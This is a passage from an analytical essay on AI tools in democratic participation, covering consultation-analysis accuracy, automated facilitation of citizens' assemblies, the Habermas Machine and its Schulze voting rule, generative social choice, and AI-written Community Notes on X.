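The Department for Transport probably has the best evidence that these tools are about as consistent as people. Where it could compare analysts with each other, its tool generally agreed with people at least as well as people agreed among themselves. A blind score of 0.75 still leaves many errors, and an average doesn't show whose comments those errors affect.

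### How a small group can vanish from an accurate count

Suppose that 50 of the 2,477 comments from California's employees raise a particular theme, and that the model labels 30 of them, misses 20, and doesn't apply the label to any other comments. It would classify 2,457 comments correctly for this theme, so its accuracy would be 99.2%. But its count would miss 40% of the comments that raise the theme.

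Accuracy looks good because most comments don't mention the theme, and each one the model leaves unlabelled counts as correct. A model that never used the label would still score 98%. Similarly, raw agreement between the Department for Transport's tool and people was over 92% in both the blind and the live tests, although the F1 scores were far apart.

The average F1 score can hide the loss too. If each of the 20 comments should have two labels and loses one, its score falls from 1 to 0.67, but the average over all 2,477 comments falls only from 1 to 0.997. A random check may also miss the loss, since a sample of 100 comments has about a 44% chance of including none of the 20.

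Evaluators need to report recall separately for each theme to find such losses. This takes a lot of reading for rare themes, since someone would have to read about 1,500 random comments to find 30 on a theme that appears in 2% of them. Evaluators can read fewer comments by concentrating on those likely to contain missed views, such as responses labelled "No Reason Given" or comments that contain words related to a small theme but lack its label.

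The UK evaluations suggest that missed labels are more common than incorrect ones. On the disability benefits consultation, reviewers added 19,047 labels and removed 6,498. When the Incubator for AI tested whether these changes affected the ranking of themes, it left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses to a question. With about 4,200 responses per question on average, a theme could appear in 200 responses and still be excluded. The exclusion was sensible because small changes can move a rare theme many places in the ranking, but it also left out the themes most at risk from labelling errors.

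The same evaluation checked whether Consult worked less well for disabled people. It found almost no difference. Reviewers marked 4.41% of disabled people's responses and 4.39% of non-disabled people's as belonging to none of the listed themes. This is good evidence against one kind of bias, but it doesn't show what happens to unusual opinions, which people in either group may hold.

Written summaries can lose minority views in the same way, and the loss is harder to notice because staff can check a missing label by opening the comment, while a reader of a summary may not know that anything is missing. The Department for Transport's blind test of theme generation comes closest to measuring this. Its tool found about 75% of the themes that human analysts had identified in the same responses, as judged by a language model that compared the two lists. In the live pilots, where people reviewed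 the tool's own list, the figure was 90%. The tool searches separately for rare themes, which the department calls "golden insights", and staff read a random sample of responses to check the list. But the department sizes that sample so that staff can be about 95% confident of missing no main theme, and they could still miss a rare one. A more direct test of summaries would use comments in which people had already counted every view, and measure how often a view held by 2% appeared in the model's summary.

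### Savings depend on how much people still read

Consult sorted the water review's 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240. Experts spent 22 hours checking the results, which is under two seconds per response, so they presumably checked only a sample. Reviewers on the disability benefits consultation typically took 19 seconds per response.

The UK government also projects that Consult could save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year, worth £20 million. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a government description of the tool, gives £20 million as the estimated amount now spent on analysing consultations, so AI would have to replace practically all the manual work to save that much. In the Scottish test, however, officials found agreeing on themes so demanding that Makinson and colleagues judged the process unsustainable for future consultations. The Department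 for Transport estimates that its own tool saves 50–70% of the cost and time of a medium-sized consultation, and projects savings of £1.5–4 million a year if the whole department uses it.

The savings are smaller when staff still read every comment. California's recycling agency piloted a tool that grouped more than 1,200 comments on a proposed rule, and staff still reviewed and answered them all. The State of California's *Efficient government* reports a 30% reduction in processing time. In the UK, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* that Consult would soon handle major consultations without officials reviewing each response. Officials would still review the themes and could search the responses on a dashboard. This saves the most time, but officials can search for a missing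 view only if they already suspect it exists.

### When the comments are not independent

Even if every comment is labelled correctly, the totals can't be trusted when one person or organisation has produced many of them. The OECD calls this astroturfing, an organised effort that imitates spontaneous public support, and lists it among the problems that moderation tools should prevent. If someone used a language model to write 300 differently worded comments on a theme that 50 people had raised, a good labelling tool would correctly count 350 comments, and removing exact duplicates wouldn't change that.

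Detecting AI-written text is an unreliable way to screen out fake or repeat participants, because honest participants use AI too. The OECD sees a benefit in letting people draft contributions with AI, since this may encourage those who would otherwise hold back. A filter for AI text could exclude a resident who struggles with writing and let through a lobbyist who writes well. It is more direct to check that each participant is a real person who has taken part only once, though this makes joining harder and can't show who wrote the comment.

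Real people also send coordinated comments, which deserve attention but aren't a random sample of opinion. The disability benefits consultation received responses through a campaign on an outside website, and the Incubator for AI evaluated them separately. They were hard to label. In the first phase, Consult scored only about 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, Consult scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. Better theme definitions may explain some of the rise, but the change is so large that neither phase's results reliably show how well Consult handles campaigns. Officials can avoid part of the difficulty by publishing a separate count of campaign responses, so readers can see how many people the campaign mobilised and what everyone else wrote.

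## Running and recording citizens' assemblies

Members of a citizens' assembly have to answer one another, unlike people who write to a consultation. Organisers have tried AI at most stages of an assembly, mainly to run small-group discussions and record what people say.

### Choosing and informing the members

Recruitment has changed the least, since organisers still contact people at random and hope they accept. In *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in Finland in which researchers drew a random sample of 30,000 people and ended up with 671 participants, about 2%. Meeting online may make it easier to accept. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) point out in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* that it helps people who have caring duties or can't easily travel. But it can shut out those who lack a quiet room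 or struggle with computers.

Members then learn about the issue, often by questioning experts. On the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which Gelauff and colleagues built, each small group can write questions, rank them and pick two for an expert panel. Dozens of groups produce more questions than a panel can answer, so the software clusters similar questions and selects a set that represents them. This takes only minutes, which avoids a break during which some participants would leave. Organisers can keep the original wording or have AI write a question for each cluster, in which case the panel may answer a question that nobody asked in quite that form.

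Members can also learn from people with direct experience. In Deschutes County, Oregon, they heard from young people who had been homeless. Josh Burgess, the local organiser, says in DemocracyNext's *A year of action in Deschutes County* that these stories did a lot to bring the group together. (DemocracyNext is an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies and helped to run this one.)

AI might speak for people who are affected by a decision but absent from the assembly. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested a tool that transcribed a live conversation and generated comments from the perspective of missing stakeholders. They used it in an assembly of 19 students on campus sustainability. Participants and facilitators said that the tool started new discussions and raised perspectives they hadn't considered, but they found some of its comments too general and worried about relying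 on AI to understand other people. A simulated homeless teenager may raise a good objection but has no real experiences for members to ask about.

### How the Stanford platform runs a discussion

Alice, the AI facilitator that Chile used in 2021, is part of the Stanford platform. The developers designed the platform for Deliberative Polling, in which a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, discuss the issue in small groups, question experts and answer the questionnaire again. Participants don't have to agree on anything or write recommendations, so the facilitator mostly needs to share out the talking and keep to the schedule. Groups of 8 to 15 people meet by video, and the software mutes everyone except the current speaker. These are its usual settings:

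| What happens | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Someone asks to speak | Gives them 45 seconds, or a place in a queue that everyone can see |
| Someone interrupts | Gives them 15 seconds, pauses the speaker's clock, then blocks another interruption for 15 seconds |
| Nobody speaks for 20 seconds | Prompts everyone to speak |
| One person stays silent for three minutes | Prompts that person privately |
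| Someone wants to change topic | Polls the group privately, and moves on if at least two people and more than half of those responding agree |
| A topic overruns its time by 20% | Moves on without asking |
| Someone reports abuse, or the software detects it | Polls the rest of the group, then alerts a human supervisor |

At the start of each topic, the software divides the remaining time among the remaining topics. For example, a group with 40 minutes for four equally weighted topics starts with ten minutes for each. If it spends the maximum of 12 minutes on the first, the other three share the remaining 28 minutes, or just over nine minutes each. The last topic can't overrun, so all the groups finish together.

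Very little of this requires AI. Speech recognition produces a live transcript, and language software scores it for abuse and tracks which arguments the group has discussed. Organisers list arguments for and against each proposal in advance, and quiet participants sometimes receive a prompt about the one the group has discussed least. The software doesn't express opinions, summarise the discussion or correct false statements. Most of the platform's other functions use timers, queues and polls. Staff monitor the rooms and can message, mute or remove participants. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, a study of the platform in use, calls it "AI-assisted" rather than AI-facilitated because the group makes many of the important decisions.

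As Gelauff and colleagues describe them, Alice's rules limit the length of each turn but don't equalise participants' total speaking time, though the OECD's review says that Alice divided it equally. Participants can rejoin the queue after every turn or ignore every prompt. The developers also tried a weighted queue, which was slightly more equitable but harder to understand. After early tests, they chose the simple queue because participants could see that it was fair.

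### From Chile to larger events

The OECD counts 514 participants in Chile, while Gelauff and colleagues list 564. The counts probably differ because Gelauff and colleagues include everyone assigned to a room, whereas published reports usually include only people who completed the surveys before and after the event.

By December 2025 more than 30,000 people had taken part in discussions on the platform. In the largest event, a 2022 forum for the technology company Meta, 7,863 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual worlds, using 19 languages. More recent events include a 2024 discussion of AI regulation in Taiwan and a 2025 discussion in Brazil about AI in public legal aid. Schools and universities have used the platform too, and one American event on civil rights in October 2025 had over 3,000 participants.

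Assigning thousands of people to rooms is easier than keeping them there. The total hours participants spent in rooms work out to an average of 4.8 hours each in Chile, out of 7.5 scheduled, and 2.4 out of five in Meta's forum. Some groups may have finished early, but many people must have missed sessions or left. Gelauff and colleagues acknowledge that attendance is more volatile online, where joining takes less commitment. If certain kinds of people tend to leave, a carefully drawn random sample becomes less representative.

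### Comparisons with human facilitators

The best evidence on whether software can replace a human facilitator comes from the Finnish experiment. Researchers randomly assigned the 671 participants to meet in person with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform. Everyone discussed the same four citizens' initiatives on drugs and fuel, in groups of about ten, with the same briefing materials and access to experts.

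Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, an account from one of the organisations involved, reports that participants in all three settings became more favourable to legalising cannabis and less favourable to cutting fuel taxes. The type of setting made no significant difference to how opinions developed or how people experienced the discussions, and almost everyone considered the event a success. The researchers say the automated version was considerably cheaper. Gelauff and colleagues report that a later audio-only trial in Nepal mostly supports the Finnish findings.

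This is good evidence that automated moderation can work, but the study could have missed a modest difference, because members of a group influence one another and each setting had only about 22 groups. The briefing materials and experts may also have changed people's minds, with the moderator mattering little in any setting. If so, the result supports using the cheaper moderator for this kind of event, but it is weak evidence about events where the moderator has more to do. For example, groups that must agree on a text have to handle conflict and compromise, which Deliberative Polling largely avoids.

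*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports a larger but less direct test. In 2021, 962 Americans discussed climate and energy on the platform, and their answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. Most moved towards doing more about climate change, though Democrats also became more supportive of new nuclear plants. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as people had rated earlier events with human moderators. But the ratings came from different people at separate events, so the Finnish comparison deserves more weight.

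### Recording the Deschutes assembly

The Deschutes assembly kept its human facilitators and used AI to document its discussions. The MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *CCC and DemNext take the first step towards developing a more transparent* (2024) explains why. Assemblies often stream their full sessions, but outsiders can't see the groups of four to six where much of the work happens. The 30 members in Deschutes agreed to let researchers record these small-group conversations.

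The team used Cortico's AI platform to summarise the groups' discussions. When members returned two weeks later, they could read these summaries, including those of groups they hadn't been in. Organisers would otherwise have relied on facilitators' handwritten notes. The summaries may have helped members remember their own discussions and learn from other groups, but the assembly had no comparison group that worked without them.

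Members still wrote the recommendations and voted on them. According to the Deschutes Civic Assembly's *Key Recommendations* (2024), they did so after more than 30 hours of learning and discussion, and the report included the recommendations that at least 75% of voting members supported. The OECD counts 23 recommendations, while a draft reply from the Deschutes County Board of Commissioners (2025) counts 22. Burgess says that the city of Bend later adopted an action plan, that the county's response was less detailed, and that the school district replied without being asked. There is no good reason to credit AI with these responses, since assemblies without it have also influenced policy.

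Recording may also make people more guarded about personal matters. Burgess reports that at least a third of the members had experienced homelessness themselves or in their families. The researchers planned to anonymise the transcripts, which protects members afterwards but may not make them feel freer to speak at the time. Organisers could investigate this by leaving some groups unrecorded and asking everyone how openly they had talked.

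### Help with writing

*Supporting Citizens' Assemblies with AI Tools*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues at the University of Turku in Finland, describes a pilot in an assembly on energy consumption in winter 2025. The researchers tested several ways of using language models to help members produce a written statement. Such models could help to word questions for experts, or to summarise, prioritise and edit arguments.

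These tasks differ in how much they can influence the result. Whoever wrote a sentence can easily check whether a model's edit changed its meaning, but when a model prioritises 50 arguments, members may never look at those near the bottom. The team evaluated the pilot by surveying participants and facilitators and observing the process, which should show whether people found the tools helpful. To find out whether the tools changed the statement's content, researchers would also need a similar group to write a statement without them.

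AI can also supply a first draft. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that human facilitators could generate a statement with the Habermas Machine and edit it before showing it to the group. This would give facilitators a lot of influence over the wording, so members would need a real chance to reject the statement.

### Tracing ideas from discussion to recommendations

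The MIT centre wanted to know why some ideas gain support during an assembly and others disappear. Three of its researchers studied this with a smaller assembly that they organised themselves, in which 19 MIT undergraduates spent three days on campus sustainability. The students drafted 29 recommendations and passed 16, each with at least 80% support. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies*, then looked for ideas that had been lost along the way:

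1. They gave every participant a microphone and transcribed more than 40 hours of audio, which contained about 6,300 speaker turns.
2. A language model read the transcripts and extracted 488 suggestions.
3. A second model converted the suggestions and recommendations into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. This let the researchers find the 100 suggestions that were least similar to any recommendation.
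4. The researchers read those 100 themselves. They judged 54 to be concrete proposals, of which 21 were not already covered by a recommendation. After merging duplicates, they had 13 missed ideas.

One of the 13 omitted ideas was to use washable plates and cutlery in dining halls all year. The 13 ideas came from 11 students and from every stage of the process, so the assembly doesn't seem to have ignored any one person or forgotten its early discussions. But the researchers examined only 100 of the 488 suggestions, so there may be more omissions. Their method would also tend to miss suggestions that resemble a recommendation in wording but differ in an important way.

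To explain changes in students' votes, the researchers also used a language model to collect everything a student had said about a proposal. One student supported a proposal that MIT should sell its investments in fossil fuels, then switched to neutral on the last day. The transcript shows that the student switched because an expert had said these investments were a tiny part of MIT's endowment, so selling them would achieve little. Six others also withdrew their support, and support for the proposal fell below 80%. Officials who saw only the final list might have concluded that the students disliked the idea, though this student still supported it in principle.

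How far to trust these findings depends on what the researchers could check them against:

| Finding | Human record or judgement behind it |
|---|---|
| Who changed their vote | The votes themselves |
| Why they changed it | A survey after the assembly, as well as the transcripts |
| The model missed almost no suggestions | The researchers' own reading of some transcripts |
| Better prompts cut false suggestions by 90% | Another language model's estimate from three conversations, which the researchers checked |
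| The assembly overlooked 13 workable ideas | The researchers' judgement |

The voting explanations have the strongest support. In the fossil fuel case, the student said in the survey that their opinion had changed, which matches the transcript. Of the six others, three also reported a change of opinion, while three said that the assembly's central question had affected how they voted. A model that treated every changed vote as a change of opinion would have been wrong about those three.

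The list of missed ideas is less certain. Poole-Dayan and colleagues say they couldn't determine why the students left these ideas out. The students may have forgotten them, or thought some too minor to write down. The researchers suggest that a future tool could remind members of such ideas during drafting. This would also test the method better, because members could say whether they had overlooked an idea or decided against it.

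### Whether AI builds citizens' skills or replaces them

An assembly that used AI at every stage could still produce a good report, but its members might learn less. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a DemocracyNext paper, argue that assemblies are valuable partly because they train people in democratic skills. They list seven: reflecting on one's own values, reasoning about evidence, dialogue, openness about feelings and conflict, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. They compare these skills to muscles, which grow with exercise and weaken without it.

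DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* judges a tool by whether people keep the skill when the tool is taken away, a test borrowed from the scientist David Krakauer. People who train with an abacus, for example, can still do arithmetic without one. Automating transcription and translation takes almost no practice away from assembly members. Automating a first summary takes away some, which may be acceptable if members can question and revise it. But the paper argues that if AI takes over facilitation or making sense of a discussion, it removes the activity that made the assembly worthwhile.

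By this standard, the Deschutes summaries seem fairly harmless as long as members could correct them. The Stanford platform is harder to classify. Chwalisz and colleagues criticise AI moderators that decide who speaks and enforce rigid time limits, and its 45-second timer fits that description. But the platform also has the group decide when to move on, and without a human moderator, members may get more practice at running their own discussion. I doubt we can tell which effect is larger by argument alone.

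Measuring people's skills afterwards could.

Jorim Theuns and Eugene Yi, who co-wrote the paper, each helped to found an organisation that makes deliberation software. Theuns runs Dembrane, and Yi co-founded Cortico, whose platform recorded the Deschutes assembly. This might incline them to prefer tools that record discussions over tools that moderate them. But they also object to giving transcripts to a language model and presenting the resulting themes to a group as "what you said", which anyone selling a recording tool would clearly be tempted to do.

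The case for automation starts with how few people take part. The political theorist Landemore describes a threshold, probably between a few dozen and a few hundred people, beyond which a group can no longer deliberate together, so most citizens are excluded. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues that taking part probably affects people more than hearing about someone else's assembly, and that automated moderation makes it realistic to include many more people. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) also favours expansion, with AI supporting participants who still exchange arguments and reach conclusions themselves.

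DemocracyNext has reasonable evidence that assemblies benefit their members. Its paper cites studies in which participants became more tolerant of other political views and more trusting of fellow citizens. Burgess met about a third of the Deschutes members nearly a year later and reports that everyone in that group had become more involved in their community, though those who came were probably among the keenest. The evidence that AI would reduce these benefits is much weaker. It comes mainly from early research on individuals using AI for thinking tasks, and the paper acknowledges that many deliberation tools haven't been tested this way.

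Supporters of larger assemblies have better evidence for their claim, because the Finnish experiment compared automated and human moderation directly. But similar opinions at the end of an event don't show that people gained similar skills. Researchers could compare those skills by bringing participants from both kinds of group together months later, without a moderator, and assessing how well they listen, give reasons and handle disagreement.

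Automated groups might still be worth having even if they did worse on such a test. If each participant gained half as much, but the savings allowed ten times as many people to take part, the total gain would be five times as large. DemocracyNext wants many people to practise these skills, so it has some reason to accept a smaller gain per person, unless cheap automated events replace the demanding assemblies that teach the most.

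## Drafting a statement that a divided group can accept

The Habermas Machine is meant to draft a statement that both sides of an argument will accept. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how people reach understanding through open discussion, but its participants don't talk to one another. They write to it in private, and it works rather like a mediator who goes back and forth between people in separate rooms.

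### From private opinions to a group statement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which a group of about five people considers a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion, usually with reasons. The average length is 65 words.
2. A language model drafts many candidate group statements from these opinions, for example 32.
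3. A second model, called the reward model, compares each person's opinion with every candidate and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The software holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings and keeps the candidates that do best.
5. Participants rate and rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each person writes a critique of the winner. The machine uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning text to produce revised statements, which the group ranks again.
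7. Participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. The researchers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the reward model on earlier participants' rankings. They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later paper by many of the same researchers, the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements. The system therefore seems to succeed more by predicting who will like which draft than by writing fluently.

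The predictions alone don't decide the outcome, because participants also rank the drafts themselves, whereas Habermolt's agents do this for absent users. But participants can choose only among the drafts selected by the simulated election. If the reward model predicts someone's preferences wrongly, that person may never see the draft they would have liked best.

### Choosing a winner with the Schulze method

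With three or more drafts, majority preferences can go round in a circle. Suppose nine people rank drafts A, B and C:

- four people prefer A to B to C
- three people prefer B to C to A
- two people prefer C to A to B.

Draft A beats draft B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Each draft loses to another, so a simple search for one that beats all the others finds nothing.

The Schulze method, the voting rule that the Habermas Machine uses, resolves this using chains of wins, called paths. A path is only as strong as its weakest win, measured by the number of people on the winning side. For example, B does not beat A directly, but B beats C with seven votes and C beats A with five, so the path from B to A has a strength of five.

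| Drafts compared | Strongest path in one direction | Strongest path in the other | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A to B: 6 | B to C to A: 5 | A |
| A and C | A to B to C: 6 | C to A: 5 | A |
| B and C | B to C: 7 | C to A to B: 5 | B |

A wins because its path to each rival is stronger than the path back. In effect, the method overrides the closest result, C's 5–4 win over A. Under another reasonable rule, which gives two points to each person's first choice and one to their second, A and B would tie with ten points each. Five of the nine people would still rather have C than A, so A's win doesn't make it a consensus.

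The Schulze method suits a model that writes dozens of drafts because similar drafts don't split the vote. Suppose three of five people favour a compromise and the other two favour a rival text. If the model writes three nearly identical versions of the compromise, the three people who favour it may each rank a different version first. The rival would then win a count of first choices, with two votes to each version's one. Under the Schulze method, every version of the compromise still beats the rival by three to two.

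### What the 2024 experiments found

Tessler and colleagues ran several experiments in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, they put 439 people into 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement, but they weren't professionals and couldn't revise their text after hearing critiques. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time.

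The machine's lead was modest, and the human mediators were amateurs. Length might explain part of the lead, since the machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's text clearer and more informative. Their ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view, although the one-page summary published with the article lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages.

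The critiques seem to help. In three further sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64–68% of the time. They might have done so merely because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another test in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine wrote some of its statements without using them. Groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques.

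Participants' own views also moved closer together. The researchers measured this by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, so a group of five split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person joining the larger side in every fifth discussion. In surveys after each discussion, participants said they had moved closer to the group's opinion 30% of the time and reported no change 60% of the time.

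There was no such movement in 75 comparison groups whose members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. These people didn't hold a conversation, although the article's summary describes them as having directly exchanged views. The result is good evidence that a well-chosen group statement brings views closer together than reading separate opinions does. It doesn't show that the machine works better than conversation, or even that the mediator has to be an AI. In an exploratory analysis, views also converged when the human mediator's statement had won.

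The researchers used software to place each text on a line between the two sides of the question, to see whose opinions the statements reflected. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. Participants' views, however, tended to move toward the majority, which grew in 29–32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20–26%. A minority could therefore gain influence over the text while losing supporters. The software measured only how far a text leaned to either side, so the results can't show whether a statement included the minority's particular reasons.

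Finally, the researchers held a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, which runs such assemblies, recruited them to match the UK population. The OECD's review lists 5,734 participants for this assembly, but that is the total for all the experiments. The assembly met for three one-hour sessions, far less time than members had in Deschutes, and covered nine questions with no expert testimony.

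Opinions in the virtual assembly shifted in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions. Support for making it easier to seek asylum in the UK rose from 39% to 51%, for example, while views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the machine's statements and the direction in which groups moved, which is some evidence that the machine wasn't steering them. But every group used the machine, so it is unclear how far opinions would have moved in a discussion without it.

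### Whether vague statements win more support

A mediator could please everyone by writing a statement so vague that each side reads it differently. The outside raters found the machine's text more informative, which is evidence against this for small groups. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) provides more general evidence. It defines a policy as ambiguous if people disagree about what it allows in specific cases. A university rule about keeping a "welcoming environment" is probably ambiguous in this sense, because readers will disagree about which speeches it forbids.

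Dong and colleagues expected ambiguous proposals to attract broader support, but found no such relationship when they applied their measure to two large public discussions. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. This is encouraging for anyone who wants AI mediators to write precise text, but the evidence is early. Language models generated the test cases and simulated the people who judged them, and the researchers had checked these simulated judgements against real people's in only one policy area.

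### Objections to the Habermas Machine

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine is built on too narrow an idea of democracy. One complaint is that the machine treats agreement as the necessary result of a discussion. Habermas thought that people must be open to agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to impose their position, but he accepted that they might not reach it. In a 2022 article he called consensus "unattainable".

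The complaint is right that the procedure always produces a winning statement, even when the group dislikes all the drafts. But the statement can still show disagreement by saying that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* gives this as one form of common ground. Organisers could also decline to publish a statement that one side rates poorly. The 2024 experiments already collected the ratings needed to do this.

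The objection that participants never argue with one another is harder to answer. Palomo Hernández points out that each person acts only four times, writing twice and evaluating twice, always alone. People therefore don't have to defend their reasons to anyone who disagrees. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), a proposal for judging how democratic an AI system is, describes the rounds of critique and revision more favorably, but also calls them a very controlled form of deliberation.

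The developers accept that private mediation may build less trust and empathy than a conversation would, but they think people may be more honest when nobody can judge them for their opinion. Which effect matters more probably depends on the purpose. Neighbours in a dispute have to live together afterwards, so a good statement may be worth little to them without better relations. A professional association that needs a position paper may lose less by skipping the conversation.

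Palomo Hernández also objects to how the researchers chose the topics, because people in a real democracy should control their own agenda. A language model generated potentially divisive questions from a list of examples, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. The criticism of the experiments is fair, but Palomo Hernández concedes that choosing questions isn't strictly part of the machine, and a council or an assembly could easily supply its own.

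Another objection is that the machine has no role for parties, unions and other organisations that connect a small discussion to the wider public, though Palomo Hernández acknowledges that many of the article's criticisms also apply to other organised forms of deliberation. A further objection is that Google has a commercial interest in making AI look good for democracy. That is a good reason for independent tests, but not evidence that the published results are wrong.

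### Using it with more people and real stakes

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* discusses what the machine would need to be useful outside experiments. It frames this question around three goals that are hard to achieve together: broad participation, equality and thoughtful discussion.

The main obstacle to broad participation is checking the result. Newer language models can read thousands of opinions at once, but it is hard to tell whether a statement for 1,000 people reflects what they wrote. A system optimized only for endorsement might also produce bland text for such a large group. The paper suggests working in layers. A thousand people would form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine those statements in batches of ten, and combine the ten results into one. People could inspect the text at every level.

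Layers could also make it easier to lose a minority's view. Suppose 30% of people hold a view and are spread evenly, so that three people at each table share it. If every table's statement leaves it out, the next layer receives 100 statements without it, and the final text omits a view held by 300 people. The first statements in the 2024 experiments gave minorities proportional weight, but the researchers only tested groups of up to five, in a single layer.

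Whether participants have an equal say depends largely on the reward model. If the model predicts some people's preferences less accurately, their votes in the simulated election are in effect less reliable. This could happen to people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. The paper proposes showing participants their predicted rankings so they can correct them. That seems sensible, though it would reduce the time the machine saves, which is one of its main attractions.

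The developers admit that the machine doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. They suggest adding an AI assistant before the group stage to answer questions or help people express their views. But a persuasive assistant could also manipulate people, and a private conversation gives it more opportunity.

The machine also depends on people being sincere. Participants in an experiment have little reason to lie, but a residents' group that could lose a car park might exaggerate its objections. The 2024 results suggest that exaggerating could work, because critiques pulled the revised statements towards the minority. The paper does not show how people would behave when the outcome matters to them, or whether they would keep trusting the machine during a political fight.

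### Several statements instead of one

Some groups are too divided for a single statement to be useful. A text on abortion that everyone could accept would probably leave out what people care about most. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, therefore use a language model to write a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict one another. Each statement represents an equal share of the group. For 100 people and five statements, the method works like this:

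1. The software looks for a statement that 20 people would rate as highly as possible. More exactly, it tries to maximise the 20th-highest predicted rating.
2. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who it predicts will like it most, and sets them aside.
3. It repeats the process with the remaining 80 people, then with 60, 40 and 20.

Fish and colleagues prove that this procedure protects any large enough group with a shared view, a property they call balanced justified representation. Let n be the number of people and k the number of statements. If a group of at least n/k people would all rate some possible statement at level θ or higher, then at least one of them must receive a statement that they rate at θ or higher. In the example, 20 people who share a view in this sense can't all receive statements they rate below θ, but 19 people can.

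The proof assumes that the language model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best possible statement. Real models do neither. When Fish and colleagues tested predictions against people's actual ratings, the average error was 0.93 points on a seven-point scale.

In August 2024, the researchers tried the method on abortion policy, surveying 100 US residents and producing five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and the fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to remain legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 residents then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 residents to each statement. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two ratings.

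This high figure covers only how people rated the statement assigned to them, not the whole slate. The researchers matched people to statements after seeing their ratings, choosing the matches that gave the best overall fit. The average rating of an assigned statement was 5.31 out of 6, compared with 2.74 for all the statements people rated. A simpler method did nearly as well. When the researchers gave all the opinions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked it for five statements, 78 people gave their assigned statement one of the top two ratings. With only 100 raters, the difference between the methods could be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that five AI-written statements can cover most of a population's views on a divisive issue, but weaker evidence that the more elaborate method is necessary.

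*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the method. It mentions another pilot, with hundreds of participants, which produced five statements on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. The paper's version of the method limits the total number of words and divides them in proportion to support. If nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would make the views look equally common. Under the new rule, the majority's view would get nine-tenths of the words.

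They tested this in a replay study, using online drug reviews and comments from an earlier Polis conversation in Bowling Green. For Bowling Green, they picked 41 people whose suggestions overlapped. The new method averaged 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.06 for a single request to GPT-4o. But a language model gave these scores, because the researchers couldn't ask the original participants. GPT-4o also wrote the statements, so the model judging them may make some of the same mistakes.

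A slate doesn't give a group a common position, so it is more useful for showing a legislature or an assembly where people stand than for settling what to do. As a safeguard for important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest having participants vote on the AI's slate alongside statements they wrote themselves. The group would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement revealed that the slate had failed to represent a large enough bloc.

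### AI-written Community Notes on X

Community Notes, a feature of the social media platform X, also tests whether a text can win support from opposing sides, but in everyday public use. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. The algorithm scores a note higher when people who have usually disagreed in past ratings both find it helpful. X shows a note to the public only if its score is high enough, and in practice the score stays too low until the note has about ten ratings.

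*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and language models write notes, while only people rate them. X opened the system to AI writers in September 2025. Anyone can build one, but X limits how many notes it can submit each day. The limit depends on the number of its notes that raters accept minus the number they reject, as a share of the total. An AI writer with 15 accepted and five rejected notes out of 100 scores 10% and can submit 50 notes a day. At 20%, it can submit 500.

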